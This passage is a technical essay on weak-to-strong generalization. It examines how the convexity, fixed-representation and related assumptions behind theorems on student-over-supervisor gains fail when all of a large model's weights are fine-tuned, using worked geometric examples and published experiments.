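# Where the assumptions of weak-to-strong theory fail when all weights of a large model are fine-tuned

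## Weak-to-strong training and the assumptions of its theories

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the strong student, learns a task from the predictions of a less capable one, the weak supervisor, and never sees the correct answers. The student nevertheless often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) named this outcome in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They found it in nearly every setting they tried, though the size of the improvement varied a great deal between tasks.

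Since 2024, theorists have proved several kinds of theorem about when the student must outperform its supervisor. These theorems concern simplified versions of training, such as a student that adjusts only its last layer or a supervisor whose mistakes come from random noise. In most of the OpenAI experiments, every weight of the student could change, and the supervisor's mistakes followed patterns that a model can learn. A theorem may therefore be correct but have little bearing on a language model, because its assumptions may not hold there even roughly.

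### The experiment

The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It also needs two pretrained models, one small and one large, which have already learned from a large body of general text. Fine-tuning adapts such a model to a particular task through further training.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. The supervisor then predicted answers for the second half, and these predictions became the weak labels. Fresh data matters because a model can memorise the answers it trained on, and its labels for those examples would then overstate its ability.

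Next they fine-tuned the large model on the second half, using the weak labels instead of the true ones, to produce the strong student. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. Its performance, called the strong ceiling, represents what the large model can do with correct labels. They scored the supervisor, student and ceiling model against true answers on the same test.

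A weak label can be hard (a single answer) or soft (a probability, such as 0.8 for "positive"). Soft labels carry some information about how sure the supervisor was. The OpenAI team used soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels (a single move) for chess puzzles.

### Gain, performance gap recovered and misfit

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The gain is the supervisor's true error minus the student's true error: 40% minus 25%, or 15 percentage points. The performance gap recovered (PGR) sets that improvement against the improvement that was possible:

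PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with true labels. Because PGR is a ratio, it can hide how small the gain is. If the supervisor scores 88, the student 89 and a student trained on true labels 90, the PGR is 0.5, but the gain is only one point, and a one-point error in measuring the student's score would move the PGR to 0 or 1. Experimenters mostly report PGR, while the theorems mostly concern the gain.

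The third quantity, misfit, is the distance between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's, measured by the training loss (the number that training minimizes). For tasks with numerical answers, this is usually the average squared difference. Computing misfit requires no true labels, which is a practical advantage.

However, misfit alone does not determine the gain. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right. A student that corrects 20 of the supervisor's mistakes but gets 5 of its correct answers wrong disagrees with it on 25 questions and scores 75. A student that corrects 5 and gets 20 wrong also disagrees on 25 questions, but scores 45. Under the best-known theorem in the field, the gain is at least as large as the misfit, so the theorem's assumptions must be strong enough to exclude students like the second.

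### Why the question matters

Companies steer chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces those rated highly. The method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably judge for safety or for faithfulness to the request. People would then be the weak supervisors, and nobody could measure a PGR because there would be no true labels to train a ceiling model on. Using a small model as the supervisor instead lets researchers study the problem on tasks that do have true labels.

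Burns and colleagues name two problems with the substitution, both of which could make the experimental results look better than they would be in the real case. First, models that learn from human text may become very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small ones. Second, the pretraining text probably contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, which would make those abilities easier to bring out.

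Researchers still use the protocol with little change. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem. The agents' best method transferred well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. A high PGR on one pair of models is evidently a poor predictor of the PGR on another, so a theory that predicted gains in advance would be useful.

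### What keeps the student from copying

Ordinary training rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. A student that matched them perfectly would repeat every mistake and have a PGR of 0, which is what Burns and colleagues expected from naive training on unlimited data. To explain the gain, a theory must therefore identify something that keeps the student from copying the labels perfectly.

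Pretraining may explain why students can beat their supervisors. If the large model already computes something close to the right answer, even poor labels may be enough to indicate which task is wanted. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in its pretraining) from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints beat their supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning then does to the pretrained model, which depends heavily on the training method.

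### Linear probes and full fine-tuning

All the layers of a neural network except the last turn an input *x* into a long list of numbers, called the representation *h(x)*. The last layer turns those numbers into an answer, in the simplest case by taking a weighted sum.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. If the representation has 1,000 numbers and the task is yes/no, training adjusts 1,000 weights and one constant, while the model's millions or billions of pretrained weights don't change. The probe can only compute scores from weighted sums of features that the model already computes. If no such sum separates sarcastic praise from sincere praise, no probe can separate them, whatever labels it is trained on.

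Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the representation changes too. Everything a linear probe could do remains possible, since training could in principle change only the last layer. But the network can also build new features or reshape old ones to fit the labels. It can therefore learn functions that are closer to the truth than any linear probe, as well as functions that match the supervisor's mistakes more closely.

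When Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels, linear probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of their language tasks, and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. This gap is why practitioners fine-tune all the weights. But much of the theory describes probes, because weighted sums of fixed features are simple enough to prove things about.

### The assumptions

The set of functions from which the student can choose is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members: for any *f* and *g* in the set and any number *λ* between 0 and 1, *λf* + (1 − *λ*)*g* is also in the set. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) assumes convexity to prove its theorem relating gain to misfit. The assumption holds for linear probes that output numbers, because averaging the weights of two probes averages their outputs. The set of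 functions a network can represent when all its weights are fine-tuned is not guaranteed to be convex. Even for linear probes, the set is generally not convex in classification, where scores are converted into probabilities.

The fixed-representation assumption is that *h(x)* is the same before and after training. A linear probe guarantees this by construction, but full fine-tuning allows *h(x)* to change, and how much it changes must be measured.

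Realizability means that some function available to the student equals the true target exactly. For a probe, this requires the right answer to be a weighted sum of features the model already has. The gap between 72% and 82% suggests that this condition fails for many language tasks. Full fine-tuning makes realizability more plausible, but a student flexible enough to express the true target may also be able to express the supervisor's errors.

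Independent errors are random mistakes unrelated to the content of the input. They average out with enough data. If a fifth of all labels flip at random, most reviews of any given kind still have the right label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a supervising model's errors are different, because its label is a fixed function of the input and the same input always gets the same wrong answer. The paper's example is a crude supervisor that marks a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and as negative if it contains "horrible". It mislabels every review like the one describing "an incredible waste of an evening", so collecting more of them does not help.

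Theorists also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the inputs for training the supervisor, training the student and the final test are all separate random draws from one population. Splitting a dataset at random more or less ensures this. But a person overseeing a more capable model would probably have to label the tasks they understood and hope the model behaved well on the rest, which come from a different population. Wen and colleagues deliberately include some of this difficulty by testing partly on data from other sources.

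The definition of the student also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Charikar and colleagues define the student as the function in its set that is closest to the supervisor over the entire population of inputs. Their finite-sample version still assumes the exact minimum on that sample, and it adds error terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, allow the student to stop slightly short of the minimum. Their theorem guarantees that some margin is small enough but doesn't give its size. Actual training is much less exact. On the language tasks, the OpenAI team trained for at most two passes over the data and stopped early according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. On the reward-modelling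 task, they trained for a single pass.

### Four families of theory

The existing theories fall into roughly four families, which differ in what they take to be the obstacle to copying.

Misfit bounds assume that the supervisor's function lies outside the limited set of functions available to the student, so the student learns the nearest function inside that set. Charikar and colleagues treat numerical prediction with squared error, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, require neither convexity nor realizability. Their guarantee concerns an average over the randomness in training both models, and it is useful only when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

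Linear and random-feature models replace both networks with weighted sums of fixed features, which in a random-feature model are chosen at random at the start. The setting is artificial, but theorists can calculate the errors in detail. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student of identical capacity, both trained to convergence, and finds that a shortage of data can keep the student from copying the supervisor's errors. With too few weakly labelled examples the student misses the signal, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. Between these extremes it can outperform the supervisor, depending on the noise and the structure of the data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, where the obstacle to copying is a penalty on large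 weights, which lets the student compensate for a supervisor that had too small a penalty.

Lang and colleagues' expansion-based bounds rely on neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same review. If wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student mostly gives neighbours the same answer, the student cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many of those neighbours wrong.

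Feature-learning models come closest to full fine-tuning because they let the representation change during training. Yao and colleagues reduce the student to a single adjustable direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining leaves that direction near the right one, early training moves it closer, and the supervisor's bias eventually stops it from getting closer still. In a related result from *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), weak labels bring out the pretrained feature for one task while the features for other tasks survive. Moniri and Hassani also analyse a nonlinear student that learns easy features from the supervisor and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

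The table shows what a representative of each family assumes, with the two kinds of misfit bound listed separately.

| Theory | Convex set | Fixed representation | Realizability | Supervisor's errors | i.i.d. data | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit bounds: Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a relaxed version for squared error | No condition | Yes | Yes, or very nearly |
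| Averaged misfit bound: Xu and colleagues | No | No | No | No independence needed, but the student must track an average over supervisors | Yes | No |
| Linear regression: Zeinalpour and Najafi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arise from random label noise and limited data | Yes | Yes, on a finite sample |
| Expansion-based bounds: Lang and colleagues | No | No | No | May depend on the input; under half of each class, with correctly labelled neighbours | In part: weak labels may cover only some inputs | No, a good fit is enough |
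| Feature learning: Yao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Systematic, with a bounded effect on training | Yes | No, the analysis follows each training step |

Only Lang and colleagues loosen the i.i.d. assumption at all, and then only to the extent that the supervisor may abstain on some inputs.

Where an entry is marked "No", the theory replaces the assumption with another condition, often one that is harder to check on a real model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average over supervisors generally cannot be computed directly. Lang and colleagues show how to estimate their neighbour condition from data, but finding the worst case exactly is intractable, so their experiments use a heuristic search. Yao and colleagues require a good starting point. In their worked examples, the proof covers only students that begin within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the true direction, although in their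 simulations students starting as far as 50 degrees away still succeeded.

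## Convexity and the misfit guarantee

Most of the theories above give conditions under which a student can beat its supervisor. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues also expresses the size of the improvement in terms of the misfit. Its proof is short and requires convexity at one step.

### The theorem

The task has numerical answers. Let *g* be the true target, *w* the weak supervisor's function and *s* the student's function, and write *d(a, b)* for the average squared difference between the outputs of two functions *a* and *b*. The theorem assumes that the student chooses from a convex set, that *g* belongs to this set, and that *s* is the member of the set closest to *w*. Then:

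d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about *w*, so the supervisor may make any mistakes, systematic or random. If the student can copy the supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than the supervisor.

The assumptions thus exclude any student whose disagreements with the supervisor make it worse on balance, so any misfit is, in Charikar and colleagues' words, "in the correct direction".

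### The proof

The student is the projection of the supervisor onto the set, in the same sense that the foot of a perpendicular is the projection of a point onto a line. The proof is accordingly a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Expanding the square gives

d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2C

where *C* is the average over inputs of (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *w*). If *C* is zero or positive, the theorem follows at once. So the task is to rule out a negative *C*, which would mean that going from the supervisor to the student leads partly away from the target.

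Take a small step from the student towards the target, to the function *p* = *s* + *t*(*g* − *s*), where *t* is between 0 and 1. This function is a weighted average of *s* and *g*, both of which belong to the set. **Convexity guarantees that *p* belongs to the set too, and this is the step that fails without it.**

Since *s* is the closest member of the set to *w*, *p* cannot be closer, so d(w, p) ≥ d(w, s). Expanding the left side and cancelling leaves

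t² d(s, g) + 2tC ≥ 0

Dividing by *t* gives t·d(s, g) + 2C ≥ 0. This holds however small *t* is, and the first term goes to zero as *t* does, so *C* ≥ 0.

The step *t* has to be small. If the set held *s* and *g* but nothing between them, only *t* = 1 would be available, and *C* could be as low as −d(s, g)/2. Substituting that value into the expansion gives d(w, g) ≥ d(s, w), which no longer contains the student's error, d(s, g). This inequality still implies a much weaker guarantee. Since the student is at least as close to the supervisor as the target is, the triangle inequality puts the student at most twice as far from the target as the supervisor is. Its squared error can therefore be up to four times the supervisor's.

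### Functions drawn as points

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, both equally common. A function is then a pair of outputs, which we can draw as a point in the plane. The squared distance between two points is twice the average squared difference between the functions. The examples below use squared distances, since the factor of two applies to every term.

For a convex example, let the student's set be the horizontal axis, with the target at (0, 0) and the supervisor at (1, 2). The student lands at (1, 0), the point on the axis nearest the supervisor. The supervisor's error is 1 + 4 = 5, the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 1. The bound holds with equality, since 5 = 1 + 4.

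The equality holds because a line runs in both directions, so a small step away from the target also stays in the set. The same argument then shows that *C* cannot be positive either. Linear probes with unrestricted weights form such a set, which probably explains why the gain in Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments was almost exactly equal to the misfit, although the theorem only requires it to be at least as large.

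For a non-convex example, let the set contain only the points (0, 0) and (3, 0), with the target at (0, 0) and the supervisor at (1.6, 0). The squared distance from the supervisor is 2.56 to the target and 1.96 to the other point, so the student ends up at (3, 0), with a squared error of 9. If the theorem applied, the error would be at most 2.56 − 1.96 = 0.60. If the set had included the whole line segment between the two points, the student could have got closer to the supervisor by moving from (3, 0) towards the target, until it matched the supervisor at (1.6, 0).

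The inequality can still hold when the set is non-convex. With the supervisor at (1.4, 0), for example, the student lands exactly on the target. Shifting one of the supervisor's outputs by 0.2 is thus enough to turn a perfect student into one that is much worse than its supervisor.

The functions that a network can compute form a continuous set, so a curve represents them better than isolated points do. Suppose the set is a circle of radius 5 centred on (0, 0), and the target is at (5, 0). If the supervisor is at (2.4, 3.2), just inside the circle, the nearest point on the circle is (3, 4), and the misfit is 1. The supervisor's error is 17 and the student's is 20, so the student is worse. If the supervisor is instead at (3.6, 4.8), just outside the circle, the student is still at (3, 4) and the misfit is still 1, but the supervisor's error is 25, so the student's error is lower by 5.

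| Student's set | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Theorem's limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two points | (1.6, 0) | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Two points | (1.4, 0) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | (2.4, 3.2), inside | 17 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Circle | (3.6, 4.8), outside | 25 | 1 | 24 | 20 |

With the supervisor inside the circle, the student's error exceeds the limit by 4. This is the student's error multiplied by the distance between student and supervisor and divided by the radius (20 × 1/5). The theorem is therefore nearly right when the set curves gently and the student ends up close to its supervisor. But a student close to its supervisor has a small misfit, so the theorem guarantees little gain.

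### Why full fine-tuning gives a non-convex set

Averaging the weights of linear probes also averages their outputs, but this is no longer true once a network has a hidden layer. A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one such unit computes max(0, *x*) when its weight is 1 and max(0, −*x*) when its weight is −1. The average of these two functions is |*x*|/2, which is V-shaped, but the average of the two weights is 0, which makes the network output zero everywhere. No other choice of weights produces the V either, because a network with one ReLU is always flat on at least one side.

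Two hidden units would be enough for this particular V. In general, the obvious way to average the outputs of two networks is to run them side by side, which takes a network twice as wide, but fine-tuning keeps the size fixed.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions a feedforward network of any fixed size can compute is never convex if the network has at least one hidden layer and uses any of the standard nonlinearities, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Their proof counts independent functions, meaning functions that are not weighted sums of one another. If the set were convex, it could contain no more independent functions than the network has weights. But it contains infinitely many, because changing the weights can shift a function along its inputs to produce new independent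 ones.

The set is not approximately convex either. Petersen and colleagues show that, for those three nonlinearities and any chosen distance, some average of functions the network can compute lies further than that distance from every function it can compute. This is less serious than it sounds, because multiplying a network's outputs by 1,000 gives another function the network can compute and makes any gap 1,000 times larger. The result also measures distance by the largest difference on any input, whereas the misfit theorem uses an average.

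The proof does not cover transformers, the architecture of current language models, which add attention layers to the feedforward ones. But the outline of the counting argument should still apply. If a network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, the functions it can compute cannot fill a convex set that has more dimensions than the network has weights. The set of functions a transformer can compute could therefore be convex only if they were all combinations of a limited number of basic functions, as they are for a linear probe, and nothing in the transformer's design suggests this.

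"Non-convex" more often describes the training loss as a function of the weights, which affects how hard it is to find good weights. Petersen and colleagues stress that this is a different property. Even if an optimizer found the best possible weights every time, the misfit theorem would still fail in the two-point example, where the student is exactly at the minimum.

Non-convexity also undermines the definition of the student as the function closest to the supervisor, because several functions may be equally close. With the standard nonlinearities, there may be no closest function, because a network can keep getting closer to some functions as its weights grow without limit.

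### Whether small changes to the weights restore convexity

These results concern every function that a network could compute with any weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and may not go far from them, and a small enough patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. If *θ₀* stands for the pretrained weights and *θ* for the fine-tuned ones, the flat approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

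where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. If this were exact, averaging two sets of weights would average the outputs, and the set would be convex. Full fine-tuning would amount to training a linear probe with one fixed feature for every weight in the model, and for numerical answers the convexity step in the proof would go through.

However, the proof involves moving from the student towards the target, so the nearly flat region has to contain both. This is plausible if the pretrained model is already close to the right answer, but less plausible if the model must change a lot to learn the task, even if the student, trained on poor labels, hasn't moved far.

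Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for this behaviour on 14 language tasks, using models pretrained to fill in missing words. They required both that the linear approximation hold at each training step and that the gradients stay close to their values before training. Fine-tuning often, but not always, met these conditions when they phrased the task as filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was ___" to a review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". A meaningful prompt was crucial. They suggest that a good prompt turns the task into a case of what the model learned in pretraining, so little has to change. They focused mainly on small training sets, of as few as a couple of dozen examples. A weak supervisor can label far more than that, which gives the student more opportunity to change.

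A training penalty can also push fine-tuning towards the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalize the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. They prove that, for squared loss and a sufficiently smooth network, the penalty limits how far the weights move, however long training lasts. Without it, their upper bound on the movement grows in proportion to training time.

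They tested the penalty on the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base and measured the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linear approximation. Even the strongest penalty left most of the gap in place. Compared with no penalty, it narrowed the gap by 39% on a sentiment task and 28% on a task of judging grammar, and it lowered accuracy by about two and five points respectively. A penalty one fifth as strong narrowed the gap by 17% and 24% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point on either task. Some of the weakest penalties widened the gap on the sentiment task.

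Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the original ones, so their measurements are only indirect evidence about full fine-tuning. Neither they nor Malladi and colleagues trained on weak labels. The near-linear regime is therefore plausible for some tasks, particularly easy ones with a good prompt, but it shouldn't be assumed when a large model trains on many weak labels. Where it does hold, the student has a feature for every weight, which may be enough to copy the supervisor completely and leave no misfit.

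### A test with a non-convex set

Charikar and colleagues ran one experiment outside the scope of their theorem. They generated artificial data from a random network that turned 8 input numbers into 16 features. They then pretrained two networks on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, a two-layer network as the weak representation and an eight-layer network as the strong one, and froze both. For each of 100 new tasks, the student learned a linear function of its 16 features from the supervisor's labels.

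In the main version of the experiment, the student's output was the linear function itself, so the set was convex. In the non-convex version, the linear function's output passed through a fixed tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function. The gain still tracked the misfit closely with all three, and Charikar and colleagues suggest that their result may hold, at least qualitatively, beyond convex sets.

This shows that the inequality can hold in practice without convexity, as does the circle with the supervisor outside it. But the experiment covers very little of full fine-tuning. The student adjusted only 16 weights, and its features stayed fixed. The only source of non-convexity was a single non-decreasing curve applied to the final score, whereas in a fully fine-tuned transformer it comes from many layers of weights acting on one another. The true tasks also had the same form as the student's functions,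 including the final curve, so the student's set nearly contained the target.

### Classification and averages of *k* models

Most language tasks in weak-to-strong experiments are classification, where the output is a probability and the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the label gives "yes" a probability *p* and the model gives it *q*, the cross-entropy is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Subtracting the part that depends only on the label leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(*p* ‖ *q*), which is zero when the two probabilities agree. Unlike squared distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two probabilities. For example, KL(0.5 ‖ 0.9) is 0.51, but KL(0.9 ‖ 0.5) is 0.37.

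Mulgund and Pabbaraju noticed that the Pythagorean argument works for a whole family of measures called Bregman divergences. To construct one, take any strictly convex curve, draw the tangent at *y*, and measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at *x*. The curve *x*² gives the squared difference (*x* − *y*)², and the curve *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) gives the KL divergence. If the student's set is convex and contains the target, the theorem for classification is

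cross-entropy(g, s) ≤ cross-entropy(g, w) − KL(s ‖ w)

where each term is an average over inputs. The guarantee concerns the loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that it does not ensure higher accuracy.

The guarantee requires training to minimize KL(*s* ‖ *w*), with the student's probability first. Ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(*w* ‖ *s*) instead, so the theorem does not apply to the usual procedure even when the set is convex.

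The set is usually not convex either, even for linear probes, because an S-shaped sigmoid function turns their scores into probabilities. Suppose that one probe switches sharply from "no" to "yes" when a certain feature passes −1, and another does so when it passes 1. Their average rises sharply at −1, stays near 0.5, and rises sharply again at 1. A single sigmoid curve cannot level off partway up like this, so the average is not a probe. The same problem would remain in the near-linear regime of full fine-tuning, where the scores would form a convex set but the probabilities would not.

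Mulgund and Pabbaraju's solution is to have the student average the probabilities from *k* classifiers, using adjustable mixing weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages, over any number of classifiers, is convex, so the theorem applies to it. But representing a member of that set exactly can take one more classifier than there are possible inputs, which is infeasible for text.

Averages of *k* classifiers can approximate the full convex set. Any member of that set is a weighted average of some classifiers. If we draw *k* of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, the average of the draws is close to the full average when *k* is large. At least one choice of *k* classifiers must do at least as well as the random draws do on average. The guarantee therefore holds with an added error term proportional to 1/√*k* for two classes, or √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes,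 so halving the error term takes four times as many classifiers.

The constant in the error term can be large enough to make the guarantee empty. In the proof, the main part of the error term is *ρ*^{3/2} × √(*c*/4*k*), where *ρ* is roughly one divided by the smallest probability that any available classifier gives to any answer. If regularization keeps all probabilities between 10% and 90%, *ρ* is 10. With two classes (*c* = 2) and 100 classifiers (*k* = 100), the term is then about 2.2. The guarantee is empty at this size because always answering "50%" gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 50,000 classifiers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's numerical calculations suggest that *ρ* could replace *ρ*^{3/2} for two classes, which would lower that number to 5,000. Their experiments with *k* = 100 came much closer to the inequality than the proof requires, so the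 proof is probably loose.

In those experiments, all 100 classifiers were linear heads on one frozen representation. This takes little compute, because the large model processes each input once and each head adds only a few weights per feature. The theorem also covers averages of fully fine-tuned models, provided that their probabilities stay far enough from 0 and 1 and that one of the models could match the target. But each member of the average would then be a complete model. For a student of four billion parameters, like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment, *k* = 100 would mean training 400 billion weights and running all 100 models for every prediction.

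The copies must be trained together, because the theorem concerns the best average, which training them separately and averaging them afterwards would not generally find. The loss for joint training is also harder to minimize, because the reversed loss for an average of heads is not convex in their weights, as ordinary cross-entropy is for a single linear head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju report lower accuracy on language tasks than Burns and colleagues did. They give the frozen representation as one reason and the difficult loss as another possible one. Developers have little reason to use a hundred times the compute when they can fine-tune one copy in the ordinary way.

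### Dropping convexity altogether

The averaged bound of Xu and colleagues needs no convexity but adds an error term. For squared loss, this term is twice the product of two root-mean-square distances, one from the student to the target and the other from the student to the average of its possible supervisors. In the two-point example, if only one supervisor was possible, the average is that supervisor and the term is 2 × 3 × 1.4 = 8.4. This raises the limit on the student's error from 0.60 to 9.0, which is the student's actual error. The inequality now holds, but it no longer rules out a student worse than its supervisor.

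Xu and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for the order of KL divergence used in ordinary training. This version also reverses the order in the errors, so it bounds KL(*s* ‖ *g*) instead of the usual KL(*g* ‖ *s*). KL(*s* ‖ *g*) is infinite whenever the true probability of an answer is exactly 0 and the student's is not, so it is poorly suited to tasks with definite answers.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error term vanishes in one example, as the student becomes very large compared with its supervisor. The student there is a ridge regression on fixed random features. It adjusts only the weights of a linear sum, so its set of functions is already convex.

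## Fixed representations and what fine-tuning does to them

Most theorems about weak-to-strong gains keep the student's features fixed, as Xu and colleagues' ridge regression does. When the answers are numerical, fixed features make the set of functions available to the student convex. They also simplify the mathematics in other ways, and all of these simplifications are lost under full fine-tuning.

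### What a frozen representation makes possible

With squared error, training a linear probe is ordinary linear regression. The trained student is the projection of the weak labels onto the functions that the frozen features can express, regardless of the starting point or path of training.

Projection is also linear in the labels. Let *g* be the true target and *e* the supervisor's error, so that the weak labels are *g* + *e*. If *P* stands for projection, the student is

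s = P(g + e) = P(g) + P(e)

The first term is what the student would have learned from true labels, and the second is what it would have learned from the supervisor's mistakes alone. If no weighted sum of the features can express some part of *e*, that part disappears. This explains the gain without reference to how training unfolds.

Theorists usually treat the supervisor as a weighted sum of its own frozen features. The supervisor and student then differ only in the quality of their features. Several attempts to use representations to predict weak-to-strong gains are based on this idea.

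In full fine-tuning, the features depend on the labels, so *P* does too. A student trained on *g* + *e* is therefore no longer the sum of a student trained on *g* and a student trained on *e*. The network may learn a feature that represents the supervisor's error, whereas a probe on the pretrained features would have filtered that error out.

### How labels move the features

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, give equations for the start of fine-tuning. They assume that the model stays in the near-linear regime for one pass over the data. Let *δᵢ* be the label of training example *i* minus the model's initial prediction, *V* the initial weights of the last layer and *η* the learning rate. Then:

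change in output at x = η Σᵢ [K_probe(x, xᵢ) + K_feat(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

change in features at x = η Σᵢ M(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ

*K_probe* depends on how similar the pretrained features of *x* and *xᵢ* are, and a linear probe has only this term. *K_feat* is the extra change in output from moving the features. *M* measures how much an adjustment made for *xᵢ* carries over to the features of *x*.

Tomihari and Sato consider training on the given labels of a dataset, but their equations also apply to weak labels. With a weak label, *δᵢ* is the sum of the true label minus the prediction and the weak label minus the true label. The first part moves the features towards expressing the right answer. The second part mostly cancels out if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered at random among similar inputs. If the supervisor makes the same mistake on all of them, the contributions add up and move the features towards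 expressing the mistake. Weak labels can therefore both improve the features and bias them, and the equations alone don't determine which effect is larger.

### Probing a student after weak training

Burns and colleagues tested whether training on weak labels improves a strong model's representation, which they took to be the activations just before the output layer. They compared five ways of training the model on a subset of their language tasks.

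| Labels for full fine-tuning | Labels for the linear probe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | Below 72% |
| None | True | 72% |
| Weak | None | Noticeably below 78% |
| Weak | True | 78% |
| True | None | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on true labels. Both probes used true labels, so the improvement must have come from the features. The fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's 78%. Weak labels can therefore improve a model's representation while its output remains biased. Burns and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well.

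The result is hard to reconcile with the fixed-representation assumption, but it doesn't establish what caused the improvement. The model may have benefited from seeing the task's inputs, whatever their labels. On the reward-modelling task, where the model must predict which of two chat responses people prefer, Burns and colleagues raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2 by first training on the text of the responses without any preference labels. Fine-tuning on random labels would have been a useful control. Alternatively, the information may already have been present in earlier layers, and fine-tuning only carried it forward to the last one.

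The experiment also does not show that the features improved in every respect. The supervisor's mistakes may have become easier to read from them too, but none of the five comparisons measures this. Someone with only weak labels could not get the 78% this way, because the final probe needs true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then looking for a probe-based method that can find it without true labels.

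### Gains without moving features

Students can also beat their supervisors when the students' features stay fixed. Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with linear probes, freezing both supervisor and student and training only new linear heads. The trends across tasks and model sizes were similar to those with full fine-tuning. The team found probes useful for trying out ideas quickly, and both the auxiliary confidence loss and bootstrapping (training a chain of progressively larger students) first showed promise in these experiments.

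They also trained probes on two frozen DINO image models, using labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The DINO models had learned from images without labels. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, giving PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42.

These results support frozen-feature theories as explanations of why a gain can occur, but they are weaker evidence that those theories describe full fine-tuning. The comparison on language tasks is qualitative, and its supervisors were also probes, so the students learned from different labels than in the main experiments. Two procedures can rank tasks similarly and still differ in how much of the supervisor's error the student learns.

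### Feature distortion

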